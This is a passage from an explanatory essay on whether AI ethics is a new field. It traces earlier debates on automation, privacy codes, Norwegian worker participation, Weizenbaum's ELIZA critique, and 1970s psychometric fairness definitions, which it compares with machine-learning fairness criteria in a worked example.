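# Is AI ethics a new field? What the history of professional and organisational ethics shows

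## What does it mean to call AI ethics a new field?

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions that AI systems raise, together with the organised work of putting the answers into practice. Its usual topics include bias in automated decisions, privacy, manipulation, responsibility for what autonomous machines do, and the opacity of machine-learning systems, whose makers often cannot tell which patterns in the data a system relies on. Philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, computer scientists and staff at AI companies work in the field, and many of them call it new. Critics answer that people have worried about computers for as long as computers have existed, and that medicine, engineering, business and government had long experience with ethics codes, committees and offices before anyone wanted them for AI.

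This disagreement is partly about what "new" means and partly about which field people have in mind, since AI ethics is closely related to other fields.

Computer ethics, the academic field that studies moral questions about computers, got its name in the late 1970s, but its subject is older. Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Ethics* that the philosopher Terry Bynum traces it to Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote in 1948 that computing machines had "unheard-of importance for good and for evil".

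Professional ethics is the set of duties people have as members of an occupation. A code usually sets out these duties, and some occupations also enforce them through licensing. For example, a doctor who has a sexual relationship with a patient can lose the right to practise. Véliz gives this example in *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019) and proposes holding computer scientists and engineers to equally high standards.

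Organisational ethics covers the rules, offices and incentives by which a company or public body tries to govern its own conduct. Alpsancar (2023) sorts what organisations do in the name of AI ethics into writing rules (codes of conduct), following them (developing products around chosen values) and checking compliance (boards and audits). Unlike a doctor's professional duties, which stay the same after a move to another hospital, a company's AI principles bind only the people who work there. The company can also rewrite them at any time, and Véliz complains that this sometimes happens quietly.

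The boundaries of AI ethics are less clear. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counts a problem as part of the field only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. The question of when, if ever, killing with AI is permissible qualifies because its answer is not obvious, not because such killing is terrible. Gao, Haverly and colleagues (2024), in *AI Ethics*, define the field more broadly as the study of how to develop and deploy AI responsibly. The choice of definition affects how new the field looks, because familiar wrongs committed with new tools fall outside Müller's definition but may make up much of the field under the broader one.

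### Four things that might be new

Calling AI ethics new may mean that its moral problems are new, that it is a new academic discipline, that it has or needs new institutions, or that the public has begun to notice it. Any of these can be true without the others. Ethical concern in medicine goes back at least to Hippocrates, yet according to Véliz, medical ethics did not fully develop as a discipline until the 1970s, and hardly any hospital had an ethics committee before then. Someone in 1975 could therefore have correctly called medical ethics a new field, even though some of its questions were more than two thousand years old.

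The claim that the moral problems are new is the boldest and the hardest to check. European Commission documents and reports by its expert groups often rely on a version of it, in which digital technology advances quickly and more or less inevitably, its speed creates risks that nobody could predict, and ethics has to catch up. Even if the risks are unpredictable, it does not follow that they call for new bodies, and governments have had other motives for setting up ethics committees, such as public distrust. Véliz points to new dilemmas, such as how to programme ethical decisions into a self-driving car, that engineers and data analysts have no special training to resolve. But this is a point about who is competent to resolve them, and people in other fields may have had something useful to say all along.

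Müller, who is more cautious, says that efforts to manipulate people are ancient but may gain "a new quality" once a system knows each user in detail. In his account, people already worried about nuclear power, cars or plastics, and AI adds the fear that it may end human control of the planet. Even the question of whether a machine could be a person has a long history in stories. Keith Miller, who wrote that part of the article by Borenstein and colleagues, starts with Pygmalion's statue and the golem of Jewish folklore. Stahl has compared the discourses of computer ethics and AI ethics to see how far they differ.

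The claim that the discipline is new has better support. Müller called it "a very young field within applied ethics", with few well-established issues and no authoritative overviews. A year earlier, Véliz had described digital ethics, the wider study of digital technology, as relatively new. *The Key Concepts of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of keywords in 83 academic papers, concluded that defining the field was "still a challenging task". As late as 2025, Ratti argued in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the literature had grown too suddenly to stabilise as a discipline with its own questions, methods and model pieces of work. Clinical ethics and research ethics have standard training, professional roles and textbooks, while AI ethics has an association for its practitioners and occasional summer schools.

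Ratti finds at least three activities called AI ethics. Some authors examine whether the outputs or aims of AI systems violate norms that society already has, such as human rights. This requires little technical knowledge. Others try to build a moral commitment into the system itself, for instance by choosing a mathematical measure of fairness and adjusting the data or the model to meet it. A third group studies how a system and the practice it enters change each other. One of Ratti's examples is a widely used health-risk algorithm that wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm treated past spending on care as a sign of illness, but spending is a fair sign only among people who can get care. These activities require different training, which fits the diagnosis of an unsettled discipline, though a field can also remain divided long after it stops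 being new.

Much of what looks like new institution-building in AI ethics seems to be existing departments taking on a new subject. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a poll of business leaders run with the consultancy McKinsey. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, and the share that gave the main responsibility for AI governance to an AI-specific role rose from 14% to 17%. Older departments still lead this work more often, with information security in charge at 21% of organisations and risk and compliance at 19%. When asked which rules influence their practice, 60% of respondents named the European Union's general data-protection law of 2016 and 43% named its AI Act. The poll left out China and relied on companies' own reports, and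 a written policy may change little in practice.

Public attention to the ethics of AI came before scholarly attention. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about automated beings in revolt against humanity, dates from 1920, and the film *Metropolis* from 1927. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that academics are "merely catching up to popular culture". News coverage and politics have changed more recently. Müller thinks press coverage helps the field but may also undermine it, because journalists often write as if everyone already knew what would be most ethical and only had to achieve it. Attention also affects the evidence of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, had fewer than 100 new incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Its coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases,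 so more reporting would raise the total even if nothing else changed.

### What publication counts can show

Scholarly attention to AI ethics, at least, grew rapidly in the late 2010s. Borenstein and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles and books whose titles contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" along with "ethics" or "ethical". They found one in 1985, none from 1992 to 1997, 7 in 2012, 21 in 2016, 128 in 2018 and 334 in 2019. The 2019 total exceeds the 275 titles from the previous 34 years combined. They found another 342 in 2020, though their count covers only part of that year.

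Later counts keep rising, though each covers a different set of papers. Gao and colleagues tracked the phrase "AI ethics". Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, searched two large academic databases for papers that pair AI or chatbots with any of a long list of terms, including "ethic", "moral" and "social impact". Stanford HAI looks at six AI conferences and counts the papers on responsible AI, a label that covers privacy, fairness, transparency and safety.

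| Source | What it counts | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | "AI ethics" as a keyword, in Scopus | 1 (2014) | 148 (2022) |
| Tararina and colleagues | AI with ethical or social terms, in Web of Science | 652 (2020) | 4,296 (2024) |
| Tararina and colleagues | The same search, in Scopus | 617 (2020) | 4,254 (2024) |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | 329 (2019) | 1,521 (2025) |

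These rows can't be read as one trend, because the studies define the subject differently. *Responsible AI* (2024), for example, used a broader definition and counted 17,799 articles since 2015. Broad searches also pick up irrelevant papers. The most influential journals in Tararina and colleagues' Web of Science results include one on geoscience and remote sensing.

A title search, by contrast, undercounts work on ethics. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, looked for 28 ethics-related words in the titles of 110,108 papers from leading AI, robotics and computing venues. They found that when such a word appeared in a paper's abstract, it also appeared in the title 11.53% of the time. Titles therefore miss most of the papers that touch on ethics, although the other AI terms the researchers tested appeared in titles even less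 often.

Changing labels cause a further problem. According to Müller, the term "AI" fell into disrepute between about 1975 and 1995, and researchers in areas such as machine learning often avoided it. Gao and colleagues first find "AI ethics" as a keyword in 2008; earlier discussions used terms such as computer ethics, information ethics, machine ethics or "roboethics". The zero counts in the mid-1990s may be due in large part to this difference in vocabulary. It probably does not explain them entirely, since Prates and colleagues also describe a real loss of interest among computer scientists, during which philosophers, social scientists and science-fiction writers kept the subject going. Gao and colleagues date the formal establishment of the discipline to 2014, which is hard to believe because they count only one use of the term that year. The date better fits the revival of AI and of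 the term "AI".

AI research as a whole has also grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise. The ethics titles on Google Scholar increased about twenty-eight-fold, from 12 to 334, in the first five of those years. The comparison is rough, because Google Scholar covers far more than conferences, but it suggests that the growth of AI research does not fully explain the burst of ethics titles in the late 2010s. Papers on responsible AI make up about 8% of the total at the big general conferences, and Stanford HAI reports little change in that share since 2019, apart from a higher figure at one conference in 2024. The specialist community is still small. In 2025 about 630 people attended FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, compared with about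 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference that Stanford HAI tracks.

These counts are good evidence that many scholars recently began to write about AI and ethics under that name, but we can learn little from them about whether the problems are new or whether anyone had worked on them before.

### The argument from history

People who doubt the novelty of AI ethics usually want more than a correction to the record. They want to change what the field does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

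1. The moral concerns that AI raises are mostly old.
2. Earlier institutions, such as professional codes, ethics committees and company ethics offices, dealt with those concerns, and we know with what results.
3. So AI ethics should build on those institutions and results instead of starting afresh.

Véliz uses this argument in comparing digital ethics with medical ethics, which on this account grew out of scandal and new technology. In 1972 the *New York Times* revealed that the subjects of the Tuskegee experiment had gone without available treatment for syphilis for four decades, and the mechanical ventilator left doctors with patients whose hearts beat although their brains had stopped working. Véliz argues that digital companies now have scandals and puzzling technologies of their own, so they should adopt what served medicine well: codes, ethics committees and respect for personal autonomy.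 The analogy is imperfect, Véliz concedes, because private interests dominate the digital world and its questions are more political. These differences matter because similar origins alone do not show that the same remedies will work.

Ratti describes a way to borrow from medicine without relying on an analogy between medicine and AI. The best-known defenders of principlism, which applies a short list of general principles to cases, hold that their principles belong to a morality common to everyone. If so, the principles apply to building AI whether or not it resembles medicine. This argument may be enough to justify adopting the principles, but it cannot justify adopting hospital committees or medical boards with the power to take away a licence.

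The historical argument rests on the continuity thesis, which is that AI ethics mostly continues older questions and practices and should build on them. The opposing disruption thesis is that AI raises moral questions, or needs institutions, for which earlier practice gives no adequate model. Both can be true, because "mostly" leaves room for exceptions and a single exception is enough for the disruption thesis. For example, one can believe that bias and privacy are inherited problems but that a machine beyond human control would be a new one. In practice, the disagreement is about the burden of proof, that is, whether founding a new body or relying on an old one needs to be justified. Calling the field young doesn't commit anyone to the disruption thesis. Müller calls it young, but also warns that people in ethics and policy tend to overestimate the impact of a new technology and underestimate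 how far existing rules, such as product liability, can reach.

One weakness of the historical argument is that an old concern may never have had an adequate answer. Privacy is an old concern, yet Müller judges that legal protection from surveillance and manipulation has shrunk massively since the days of letters and analogue telephones, despite some recent European gains. If that is right, the history of privacy is more useful as a warning than as a model.

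An institution that worked in one setting may also fail in another. In the United States, universities that take federal money must meet standards for research on human subjects, and a review board examines each plan before data collection begins. Borenstein and colleagues contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it online. Malicious users taught it to publish anti-Semitic abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Borenstein's co-authors Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky ask whether private industry has, or should have, comparable oversight, and what a board should do when the human subjects are internet users in general. They add that board members may know too little about AI to judge its risks. They still consider the review board a model worth adapting and note that many universities have begun to fix its shortcomings.

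## What ethical problems did people see in computers before 1985?

Between the Second World War and 1985, when the first major computer ethics textbook appeared, people worried mainly about computers being used to wage war, replace workers, store personal records and substitute for human judgement. Most of these people were mathematicians, trade unionists, officials or computer scientists, and few were philosophers. Some won laws that still bind governments and employers, while others only published their objections.

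### Wiener on weapons and jobs

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener worked on the mathematics of predicting where a plane would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener (1947) refused. Scientists customarily shared information with anyone who seriously asked for it, but the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that providing it "is not a necessarily innocent act". He believed that once knowledge of a weapon spread, somebody would almost certainly use it, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians without protecting anyone at home. He would therefore publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he also thought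 that continuing wartime secrecy in peacetime would take all responsibility away from scientists, and he objected to any censorship in which he had no part.

Wiener's refusal to give the company the paper had little practical effect. He admitted that the government owned the paper and that the company could get it with enough effort. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist weekly *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

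Wiener looked for allies on automation. After a large corporation asked him whether to go into automatic controls, he wrote his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* to warn the head of the American car workers' union about what was coming (Wiener, 1949). He described a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, drive motors and shafts, and use more sensors to check that the shafts had moved as intended. With a suitable program for each industry, such machines would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drained the supply of workers.

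He turned the corporation down, but he did not think this was enough, because someone else would soon sell it the same idea. So he offered to back the union whether it chose to help produce the machines itself and keep the profits for the benefit of labour, or to try to suppress the technology completely. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for an honest company, and he knew of none that was also strong enough to keep control of the results.

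Wiener (1950) took the argument to the public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. Clerks were at risk as well as factory workers, since the new machines replaced low-level judgement much as earlier ones had replaced muscle. He did not expect owners to hold back, because an industrialist could take a quick profit and get out before the crash. He also warned that one group of people might use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, a warning Müller (2022) highlights in *The History of Digital Ethics*. Wiener was a little more hopeful in the 1954 edition, after two meetings with business managers who seemed aware of the dangers. According to Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, Wiener's views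 offended or embarrassed most of his scientific colleagues, who thought him an eccentric at best on matters outside mathematics.

Wiener's approach to the unions never produced the joint planning he wanted, according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that Reuther instead bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would have weakened employers' incentive to replace workers with machines. In 1955 Ford agreed to a weaker version, a fund that topped up unemployment benefit for laid-off workers, and other car makers followed. The union federation AFL-CIO campaigned unsuccessfully for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay.

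### Machines with the wrong purpose

A decade later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, asked whether anyone would be able to control the machines, whoever owned them. He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. It scored each possible move on numerically weighted features, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

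Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may not know that they need to stop it, even though the off switch works. Wiener compared them to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand up because he cannot sense how his body is placed. The outcome then depends on the goal that people set at the start, and people often set goals badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wants. A machine for fighting nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that the country would not survive. Wiener concluded that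 people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

He had made the point more simply in a 1949 essay that the *New York Times* requested but never printed. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them, not what people ought to have asked.

The 1960 sentence is well known among researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes it as an early version of that problem, but omits Wiener's reason, which was that the machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to gather the data they need to intervene. Wiener's argument implies that a badly instructed machine would be much less dangerous if people could watch and correct it.

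Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, to believe otherwise is to believe in magic or to treat the human will as an illusion.

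This is a good reply to the part of Wiener's article that revived the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would come to rule over people. It does not answer the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its program specifies. The point that a machine's goals follow from the programmer's does not answer it either, because programmers can fail to see what follows from their own goals.

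Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI no threat to man and expected it to reduce technological unemployment. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that history had largely proved those fears unjustified. He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain and so had seen no great harm in them. The dispute produced no law or professional rule, and the question stayed at the margins of AI research for decades.

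### The American automation debate

The argument about jobs had a much larger audience. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In March 1964, 34 activists, professors and technologists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers argued that industrial societies distribute income through jobs, and that cybernated industry would need fewer and fewer workers. Output could therefore keep growing while more and more people had no wages to buy it with. They proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, with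 public works and training to ease the transition. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* reports that over five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the document within about a year.

Economists disagreed about whether automation was to blame for unemployment. Some blamed weak demand, which a tax cut or more public spending could cure. Others blamed automation, which called for retraining or a new way to share out income. A sceptic in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production in the coming decade and that eight of those were already highly mechanised. In an exchange of letters that also involved Keyserling, the sociologist Daniel Bell rejected the "apocalyptic vision" of writers who predicted a radical break with earlier technological change.

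Congress set up a national commission on the subject later in 1964, with both Bell and Reuther among its members. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed unemployment mainly to weak demand. The commission concluded that technology destroyed particular jobs but not work in general, and that unemployment had stayed high after the Korean War because the economy grew too slowly to absorb both rising productivity and a growing labour force. Yet its remedies were close to the memorandum's. It recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could find no others. Congress enacted neither at the time. A plan for a minimum family income under President Nixon passed the House but failed in the Senate, and a public jobs programme ran from 1973 until the early 1980s.

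The sceptics were right about total employment in the following decades. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that automation has not raised long-run unemployment nearly as much as Wiener feared. But it also reports that more than a million factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Low overall unemployment did not settle what society owed those workers, but politicians had less reason to ask once the rate had fallen to about 4% by 1966.

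### Fair information practices

Concern about privacy had the most lasting results. It was older than computers, and Müller notes that Prussian postal rules protected the privacy of letters as early as 1712. In the mid-1960s American officials proposed a national data centre that would pool records from many federal agencies. Members of Congress attacked the plan in hearings, and the government dropped it. In 1972 the secretary of health, education and welfare appointed a committee to study automated personal records more generally, and the computer scientist Willis Ware became its chairman.

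The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), started from the observation that nobody can keep all personal information secret, because hospitals, employers and welfare offices need some of it. It therefore treated privacy as a matter of fairness between the organisation that keeps a record and the person it describes, who should have some say in its contents and use. The committee turned this into a code of fair information practices:

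1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
2. People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must have a way to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People must have a way to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

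The committee wanted Congress to impose the code on all automated systems of personal data, public and private, and to let individuals enforce it in court. It did not want a new regulator. The Privacy Act of 1974 put most of the code into law, but only for federal agencies, and it allowed them to disclose records without consent for any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. American companies remained subject to separate, narrower laws, such as the one on credit reports.

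European countries went further. Sweden's 1973 national data law covered private firms and created an authority to license their files. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines based on similar principles. The European Union's 2016 data-protection law, which ranked first in Stanford HAI's poll on influences on responsible AI, still gives people the right to see and correct their records and limits the use of data for new purposes. This history is one of the best examples of the continuity thesis, although the code works best where there is a record about a particular person that someone can look up and correct.

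### Norwegian workers and the design of systems

Norwegian trade unionists wanted a collective say over the computer systems that employers were bringing into factories, whereas the American code gave rights to individuals. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-invented the programming language Simula. The researchers first planned to study the new systems and write reports for the union, but came to doubt that reports would change anything. They decided that any action that gave a local union more influence would count as a result. Workers at several plants then studied the systems that planned and monitored their own work, and drew up demands.

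These demands led to formal agreements with employers. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers agreed that management must tell workers about new computer systems early and in language that non-specialists could follow. The agreement also let workers elect their own representatives on computing. The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees a right to take part in designing the systems used to plan and carry out their work, and the act that replaced it in 2005 kept this right. Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark started similar projects.

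The practice was harder to keep up than the law. Local representatives needed time and training, and when employers began to buy finished software from outside suppliers, less was left to design in the workplace. Among researchers the approach survived as participatory design, which often means consulting future users about a product without giving them power to bargain over it. Still, Norwegian unions had done roughly what Wiener urged Reuther to do in 1949, which was to form a policy on computers before employers had settled the matter. Their strong position in national bargaining helped, and many other countries would struggle to reproduce it.

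### ELIZA and the limits of calculation

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a program called ELIZA that could hold a typed conversation. It found the highest-ranked keyword in each sentence, split the sentence according to a pattern and reassembled the pieces into a reply, changing words such as "my" to "your". If someone typed "I am unhappy with my job", it could reply "How long have you been unhappy with your job?" When it found no keyword, it made a stock remark or went back to an earlier topic. The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back, a role that a speaker can play with almost no knowledge of the world.

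People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, reports that some psychiatrists took the program as evidence that computers would soon provide automated therapy, and that students and staff at MIT became emotionally involved with it and told it intimate things. Weizenbaum put this down to "powerful delusional thinking". *Beyond humanism* criticises him for this and argues that he could never make sense of the pleasure his colleagues took in the program. The criticism is partly fair, since people can enjoy confiding in a machine while knowing what it is. But it does not address his other worry, about professionals who were ready to hand patients over to a machine.

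Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding, which both computers and people do, from choosing, which only people do. Each step in a robot program's calculation can be explained by the step before it, until the chain ends with an instruction from someone else. A person's reasons may also form a long chain of calculations, but in a truly human act the last answer is "because I chose to". Weizenbaum concluded that computers should not replace people in work that requires respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy, even if computers could do it. He also opposed projects that met no pressing human need and might have irreversible side effects, such as speech recognition, which he feared would make it easier to monitor telephone calls.

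John McCarthy, who had helped name artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He called it "moralistic and incoherent" and complained that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. The two men had already argued about judges. In the book, Weizenbaum says McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question in his review, but changed "tell" to "eventually tell".

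McCarthy's question is about knowledge, but Weizenbaum's objection was about who has the right to judge, and a computer could know everything a judge knows and still lack that right. McCarthy was correct, though, that the book gives little help with ordinary cases. For instance, it is hard to say whether approving a loan or taking a patient's medical history requires a choice or only a decision.

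The profession did not adopt Weizenbaum's proposed limits as rules. France passed a law in 1978 that barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, but it did so mainly because of a public scandal over a government plan to link personal files.

### Did Wiener found computer ethics?

Bynum states that Wiener founded computer ethics as a field during the Second World War and that his 1950 book gave it a comprehensive foundation, including an account of the purpose of human life, four principles of justice and a method. Bynum says almost no one then worked on the field until the mid-1960s. That is true at most of philosophy, because unions, economists and journalists argued about the ethics of automation for much of that period, and Wiener was among the people they read.

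Bynum himself supplies the best evidence against the claim that Wiener founded computer ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, he acknowledges that Wiener apparently did not see himself as creating a branch of ethics, and that Walter Maner, who named computer ethics in the 1970s, did not know Wiener's work on the subject at the time. Maner got the idea from teaching medical ethics. He discussed it with his colleague Deborah Johnson, who later wrote the standard textbook, and in 1978 he inspired Bynum at a workshop. James Moor's classic 1985 essay won a competition that Bynum had organised. None of these steps, as Bynum describes them, involves Wiener. Donn Parker, who led the work on a code of ethics for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), came to the subject through computer crime.

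Bynum also created part of the likeness between Wiener and his supposed heirs. Wiener stated his principles of justice without naming them, and Bynum added the names. Wiener never described a method either, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article infers one from his practice and describes it in terms borrowed from Moor's essay, which helps explain why it resembles Moor's.

Some early writers had a limited influence on later ones. Weizenbaum's book quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that people understand too late, and Weizenbaum thought it had already come true. Moor discussed Weizenbaum in a 1979 article on whether there are decisions computers should never make. Other people reached similar concerns independently. In 1968 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how people in a computerised world could stay free "from the control of anonymous powers",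 and called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Soon afterwards, as Müller recounts, he became founding director of a Max Planck Institute for the study of life in a scientific and technical world, which the Max Planck Society wound down in the 1980s.

Wiener is therefore better described as a predecessor of computer ethics than as its founder. He saw many of its problems early, but Maner had to rediscover them in the 1970s. Maner started a field without knowing who had already worked on its questions, which is what critics now accuse AI ethics of doing.

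## Were today's mathematical definitions of fairness known in the 1970s?

American psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, knew most of today's mathematical definitions of fairness by 1976. They also proved that some of these definitions conflict. Machine-learning researchers arrived at many of the same formulas again in the 2010s, and Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, matched the two sets one by one. Fairness is an unusually good test of the continuity thesis because we can check whether an old formula and a new one are the same. On most topics in AI ethics, we can only say that an old worry resembles a new one.

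### Civil rights law and the first formulas

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by institutions that received federal money, including universities. Employers and universities relied on tests, and people soon asked whether the tests discriminated. Also in 1964, an official in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, and that its five-minute screening test took no account of the effects of a deprived background. The state's supreme court found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

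T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a large test publisher, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in work published in 1966 and 1968. She defined a test as biased for a group if the group's college grades are consistently higher or lower than a single line for all students predicts from their test scores. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they got. By Cleary's definition this is an error in their favour, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may be more biased than the test.

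Robert Thorndike had raised the general form of this problem in 1971. He complained that earlier researchers had assumed the measure of later performance was "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". He also noticed that a single prediction line can still produce different error rates in groups with different success rates. He proposed that a group's share of the places should match its share of the people who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

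In *Bias in Selection*, Cole explained how Cleary's approach can hurt able applicants. When a test predicts poorly for one group, the predictions for that group's members stay close to the group's average, so they need relatively higher scores to reach the cut-off. Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of their group, and called this the "equal opportunity model". In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published the same condition for machine learning and called it "equality of opportunity".

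Linn's *Fair Test Use in Selection* (1973) reversed Cole's condition to require that the same share of the people selected from each group succeed. Linn described this rule without recommending it. Cleary treated fairness as a property of a test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn thought it depended on how a college or employer used the test, since the same test can be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another.

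### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from a blue group and 1,000 from a green group take a test. In the blue group 500 are qualified, and in the green group 200. The test selects 500 blue applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 green applicants, of whom 160 are qualified.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (TP, true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected (FP, false positives) | 100 | 40 |
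| Qualified but rejected (FN, false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (TN, true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, is 80% in both groups. The share of qualified people the test selects is also 80% in both. But the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people the test selects, is 20% in the blue group (100 of 500) and 5% in the green group (40 of 800).

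The next table applies the 1970s definitions to these numbers, including four that Richard Darlington wrote in terms of correlations in 1971 and two that Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered in 1976. R is the test score, Y is later performance, Ŷ is the performance that Cleary's line predicts, G is the group and ρ is the correlation between two variables. Where a definition needs scores, selected or qualified counts as 1 and rejected or unqualified as 0. "Normal" marks a match that holds exactly only if the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve.

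| Definition | Formula | Machine-learning counterpart | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | Y − Ŷ averages 0 in each group at every score | Sufficiency (normal) | Not met |
| Thorndike (1971) | (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) equal across groups | No common name | Met: 1 and 1 |
| Darlington's first (1971) | ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | Sufficiency (normal) | Not met |
| Darlington's second | ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y) | No common name | Met |
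| Darlington's third | ρ(G,R) = ρ(G,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | Separation (normal) | Not met |
| Darlington's fourth | ρ(G,R) = 0 | Independence, or demographic parity (normal) | Not met |
| Cole (1973) | TP / (TP + FN) equal across groups | Equality of opportunity | Met: 80% and 80% |
| Linn (1973) | TP / (TP + FP) equal across groups | Predictive parity | Met: 80% and 80% |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), conditional probability | Cole's condition, and TN / (TN + FP) equal | Separation, or equalised odds | Not met: the second share is 80% and 95% |
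| Petersen and Novick (1976), equal probability | Linn's condition, and TN / (TN + FN) equal | Sufficiency | Not met: the second share is 80% and 95% |

Independence, separation and sufficiency are the three main families of group fairness definitions in machine learning. Independence means scores do not depend on a person's group. Separation means that, among people with the same true outcome, scores do not depend on group. Sufficiency means people with the same score have the same chance of success, whatever their group.

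The test fails Cleary's definition here only because it reports just pass or fail. Among the rejected applicants, 20% of the blue ones are qualified but only 5% of the green ones, yet all receive the same "fail" score. A test with finer scores could select exactly the same people and still satisfy Cleary. The correlation between group and selection is about 0.31, the same as between group and qualification. Darlington's first definition would require a correlation of 0.45 between group and selection, and his third would require 0.22.

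### Why the definitions conflict

These results do not depend on a special choice of numbers. Thorndike's ratio equals Cole's share divided by Linn's, so a test that meets any two of the three must meet the third. The false positive rate also follows from the other quantities. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

false positive rate = (share of qualified people selected) × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

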